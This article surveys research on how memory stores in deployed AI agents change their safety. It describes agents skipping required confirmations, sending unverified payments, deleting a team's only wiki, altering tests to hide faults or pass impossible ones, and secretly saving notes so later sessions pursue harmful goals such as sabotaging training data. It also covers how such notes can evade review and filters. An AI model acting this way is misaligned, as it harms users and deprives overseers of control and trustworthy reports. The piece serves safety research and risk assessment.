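Developers usually test a model's safety before release, when its store is empty or holds only material created for the test. People then use the model in agents that accumulate notes and tools for months. The test results still apply to the model's weights, but the agent's behavior now also depends on what is in its store, so it may behave in ways the tests never showed.

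Suppose the spreadsheet agent always asks the accounts department before it deletes a row, both in the developer's tests and in its first month at work. In the second month, an employee gets tired of confirming duplicates and tells it to stop asking. The agent saves the note "Delete rows without asking." In the eighth month, it cleans a file of disputed invoices and deletes several that the company needed. Nobody attacked the agent or changed its weights, and the developer's tests were accurate for an agent without that note.

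The model can also change while the store stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that most memory benchmarks test an agent at a single moment with a fixed memory system, whereas companies upgrade the model behind a store and sometimes clear or move the store itself. A new model may therefore start with notes that an older one wrote, a combination that neither model's safety tests covered.

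### Two predictions

A model is aligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users would endorse. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Seth Herd, 2025) argues that saved beliefs can change a model's alignment in practice even if its weights stay fixed. Herd expects developers to give agents memory because agents that learn on the job are more useful. These agents will save their conclusions, some of which will change how they apply their goals. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent instructed to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some AI systems, and then apply the instruction very differently.

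Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent this kind of learning without also preventing useful learning. He doesn't claim to know whether an agent's values would get better or worse as it reflected on them. His evidence is anecdotal, such as reports of ChatGPT sessions that produced claims of self-awareness and a desire to survive, to which the product's memory may have contributed. He calls these signals noisy and hadn't tried to reproduce them.

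Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, gives another reason to expect harmful goals in particular to spread. If an agent adopts a long-term goal in one session out of many thousands, it can't achieve the goal in that session, so it has a reason to leave notes that will make later sessions pursue it too. An agent that wants only to finish its current task has no such reason. A goal that was very rare at first could therefore become common among agents that share a store. Tests before release would probably miss it, because almost no session would have the goal yet.

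In Mallen's example, an agent dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and secretly saves a note about it. Later sessions build on the note until the agent has a goal strong enough to motivate sabotage, such as tampering with the data used to train future models. Mallen called this risk speculative. In a 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he describes the spread of such goals during use as the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers. But he considers it "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable, poor at hiding what they do and weak at long-term planning.

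The two arguments rest on several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Saved notes can make an agent less safe | Several experiments have measured this |
| A model that passed its tests sometimes adopts a harmful long-term goal during use | No clear example |
| The agent saves such a goal, and later sessions act on it | Experiments with models that researchers prompted to be misaligned |
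| Long-term goals spread more than other content does | Mallen's reasoning |

### Measured changes in safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they accumulated experience. One coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests it complied with successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

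Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and the feedback on them. In one case, the history led a medical agent to offer only reassurance and breathing advice to a user who had been shot. With the histories, seven leading models of the time responded unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and they never did so without them. The researchers designed the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so this figure doesn't show how often real stores have the same effect.

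A longer simulation suggests how such a shortcut can arise. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable and then collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A test at round 50 would not have revealed the problem.

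*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. The work comes from the same Shanghai laboratory, so it isn't an independent replication. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Field | No history | With history | With history and a corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
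| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, so a history of this kind doesn't affect every model. Many of the other models responded unsafely in the sales cases even without a history, which no model in the 2025 study did, so the cases or the judging may have changed between the studies. Each model had only about ten cases per field, but the increases in unsafe responses in customer service and medicine are much too large and consistent to be chance.

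Saved tools can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then got a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. On average, eight models produced an unsafe result in 65.5 per cent of the second jobs. The newer models in the 2026 test did so in 24 to 56 per cent.

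Accumulated experience can also leave safety unharmed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gave agents 48 hours to read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let them rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested them with 30 malicious web pages. Each model fell for between one and six fewer pages than before, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Moltbook also had an unusual number of discussions about security, which may have made the agents more careful.

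The clearest evidence comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote their own notes while doing small chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent saved a note, and the harness loaded it in a new session with a much more serious task. In one example, an agent with such a note sent $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. The experiment also covered notes that agents saved after working with users who wanted stricter feedback and after legitimate repairs to outdated software tests.

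| Source of the note | Harmful behaviour in the later task | Model | No note | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to stop asking for confirmation | Acts without a needed check in everyday tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| Request to stop asking for confirmation | Acts without a needed check in everyday tasks | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% |
| Complaint about uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
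| Repair of outdated tests | Cheats to pass impossible tests | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Repair of outdated tests | Cheats to pass impossible tests | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

With no memory, the agents almost always made the necessary checks, so they would have earned a near-perfect score on these tasks in an ordinary safety test. The note about confirmation even led them to skip checks they could have run without disturbing the user. But the researchers designed the tasks to reveal this problem, loaded the note every time and mostly tested Claude models. Agents would probably skip necessary checks less often in ordinary use, where the harness might not retrieve the note and most tasks aren't dangerous.

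Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a related effect in all eight models they tested. Remembered traits, such as a user's impatience or concern about costs, led agents to choose worse tool settings in tasks where the trait was irrelevant. Agents did this at rates of 38 to 83 per cent, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the memories were neutral.

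These results support Herd's claim that saved material can change how an agent applies its goals, but they don't show that an agent acquired a new goal. An agent that deletes rows without asking may still be trying to do what its user wants, while misjudging how far the instruction extends.

### Can a harmful goal pass from one session to the next?

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested part of Mallen's argument. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a harmful goal that it couldn't carry out yet. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt received an unrelated task and the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent regarded a team's wiki folder as a security risk but had no permission to delete it, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, followed the note and deleted the folder, which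 was the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the harmful action occurred in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18 per cent when the prompt described only the agent's values and beliefs. In further tests, harmful goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work and passed from weaker models to stronger ones.

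The experiment shows that a later agent may act on a harmful goal it finds in its notes. But the first agent had that goal only because the researchers gave it one, and Das and colleagues say that current models don't generally pursue such goals. Even the weaker prompts could encourage an agent to save information, since one of them described an agent that keeps working notes on what its environment permits.

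Mallen's argument also requires the goal to become more common over time. As an illustration, suppose that 500 later sessions read a harmful note, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of adopting the goal and writing another note that equally many sessions will read. The expected number of new notes is

$$500 \times 0.001 = 0.5,$$

so the goal would tend to die out once the harness stopped loading the old notes. If the chance were 0.4 per cent, each note would lead to two more on average, and the goal could spread. The 58 and 18 per cent figures can't replace the probability in this calculation, because they count how often the second agent carried out the harmful action, whether or not it adopted the goal and passed it on.

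Behaviour can spread between sessions without any plan. In Redwood Research's 2026 article, Mallen gives the example of xAI's Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. He attributes this to earlier posts that later sessions could read. The case shows that a strange trait can become common during use, but this trait was very easy to notice, unlike a goal an agent is trying to hide.

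### Does it help that people can read the store?

People can read and edit a text store, unlike changed weights, so developers can check it for safety problems. They can filter the notes before the harness loads them and compare this month's store with last month's. If a problem appears in a test, they can copy the store, delete one note and repeat the test to see whether that note caused it.

Mallen adds that developers can always go back to the model as it was before it had a store. That model wasn't consistently misaligned, so they could ask it to check the store for signs of a spreading goal. They could also clear stores from time to time, or keep several separate ones so that a harmful note reaches fewer agents. But the model has to read the store to check it, and if the notes persuade it, it may not report them.

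**Volume** is the most obvious limit on reviewing stored notes. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents and each saves 20 notes a day, for a total of 100,000. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless notes would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to check at one minute each. If only a few of the notes were harmful, reviewers could easily miss them.

**Privacy** can prevent people from inspecting a store at all, because an agent's notes may describe a patient's illness or a company's unpublished accounts. The model's developer knows most about what to look for but may have no right to read a customer's store, while the customer, who may read it, might not recognise a problem.

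**A note can look harmless and still lead an agent to act unsafely.** Every conversation in *The Memory Trap* was innocent, so a filter for malicious content would have found nothing. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the users' instructions, and it rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader. But how much broader a note was didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of runs when the researchers loaded the original transcript instead of a note. A tester therefore has to run the agent with a note to find out whether the note is dangerous.

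Automatic checks have the same difficulty with deliberate messages. In one comparison by Das and colleagues, a language model that inspected each note reduced the share of runs with a harmful action from 71 to 34 per cent. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11 per cent but not to zero, because agents wrote the goal to ordinary files in 74 per cent of sessions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* likewise reports that agents on the OpenClaw platform kept what they had learned in several places, including logs, program code and skill files, so someone who reads only the official memory folder would miss much of it.

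**The store may not be text.** Future agents may save activations, which people can't read. Mallen recommends keeping stores in text but warns that this could put a developer at a disadvantage if activations work better. Models might also hide messages in text that looks ordinary. The safety benefit of a readable store therefore depends on developers choosing text and on agents writing notes that mean what they appear to mean.

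### Testing an agent that has a history

The most direct solution is to fill the store before testing. A tester could write a realistic store by hand, have a model generate one, or let the agent work for a while and save its own notes. Mallen also suggests planting harmful notes in artificial stores to see whether they spread.

How the tester fills the store can change the result. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents had to respond to a software test that had correctly detected a broken safeguard, such as an access check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82 per cent of runs when it had its own notes from earlier repairs, compared with 1 per cent when it had a transcript of the same repairs and 3 per cent when it had no memory. A tester who had loaded only the transcript would have concluded that the agent's experience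 was harmless.

An artificial store may also lack the history of a real one. After a year, a real store contains the notes that survived many rounds of retrieval and rewriting. Mallen doubts that developers can reproduce this process before release, even if they can build a store of the right size. For example, the collapse at round 60 followed one unreasonable refund that a tester might not have thought to include.

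This is a reason to repeat tests during use. But if an agent's violations increase over a year, the cause may be a change in its work rather than its store. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the emails of an employee at Enron, an American company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became more sensitive as the collapse approached, and violations accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without.

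Their solution is to keep the test questions fixed and change only the store. They save a copy of the store after every 200 interactions and ask the same questions with each copy, without letting the agent save anything from the test. They then repeat each question with no store. A response counts as a violation caused by memory, *U* = 1, only if it is unsafe with the store, the response without the store is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. For a set *T* of test questions and a store built from ℓ interactions, the violation rate is

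$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} U(x, \ell).$$

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory systems on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar. With systems that search widely through old material, the violation rate generally rose as the store grew, reaching about 30 to 50 per cent. With a system that favours recent material, it stayed at about 10 to 20 per cent. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. The researchers chose many of the questions because they had caused violations in a pilot test, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

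Some violations came from summaries that combined harmless facts. In one case, the agent had emails stating that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised these as a range for European staff and later promised a third employee £20,000.

The researchers also trained a program to predict violations from the question and the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in the two simulated workplaces, but its published scores imply that about half its warnings were false alarms. A harness could respond to a warning by removing the suspicious notes or having the model answer without the store, but the agent would lose useful information with each false alarm.

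Repeated tests can still miss rare problems. If one store in 1,000 has developed a harmful goal and a developer tests 100 stores at random, the chance of missing all such stores is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90,$$

even if the test never fails to recognise one. A developer could improve the odds by choosing stores that have changed quickly or that many agents share. It would also make sense to repeat the tests whenever a new model takes over an old store. Mallen notes that repeated audits take substantial resources, and that the people who do them may already be busy with the next model.

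### Will an agent continue what it finds?

In another kind of test, the tester puts a record of earlier misconduct in the agent's context window and observes whether the model continues, corrects or reports it. This measures how easily misconduct could spread, without waiting for a model to misbehave by itself.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tasks in which a weaker model has cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. A stronger model then takes over the session and its files. To pass, it must check the earlier work, repair it and tell the team. The most advanced models passed 97 per cent of the tasks when they started them themselves but only 81 per cent when they took over. In many of the failures, the model identified the cheat as wrong but kept it. Showing the model a list of the earlier changes had mixed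 effects. These models inherited an unfinished session instead of a store of old notes, but agents that share a codebase may face a similar situation.

How the harness presents old material could also matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether examples of bad answers in the context window lead a model to give harmful answers to other questions. When the examples appeared as records of an assistant's replies, the rate of harmful answers was 3.9 per cent, but it rose to 52.3 per cent when the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style. When the examples appeared in a document, the same request raised the rate from 0 to 68.0 per cent. The request had no effect when the examples were safe. A tester should therefore load an agent's old logs exactly as its harness does, because a different introduction could change the result.

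A model may also notice that the history isn't its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses 500 transcripts of misaligned behaviour and checks whether models recognise that someone planted them. A misaligned model could pass such a test by confessing to planted misconduct while hiding its own, but only if it could reliably tell the two apart. The test shows less about how models would continue their own work as it becomes easier for them to recognise planted history.

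### What do developers report?

Developers describe a model's tests and dangers in system cards and risk reports. According to Mallen's review for Redwood Research, most of those he examined in 2026 don't cover the spread of misalignment during use. These include OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. Meta's report does combine its evidence into an overall assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Developers have since released newer models, whose reports may cover more.

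The exception is Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos, which has a section on misalignment that spreads between copies of the model. Mallen says Anthropic didn't expect such spread, and that one of its main reasons was that Mythos wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and secretly carrying them out. He largely agrees, but objects that the report's overall conclusions never return to the subject and that this reason will stop applying as models improve.

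Developers might argue instead that misalignment didn't spread among their earlier models, so it is unlikely to spread in a slightly better one. Mallen considers this reasonable only if the new model's abilities and working conditions closely resemble those of the earlier models. He wants risk reports to treat the spread of misalignment as a separate danger, and to assess whether a model's motivations change after release instead of assuming they don't.
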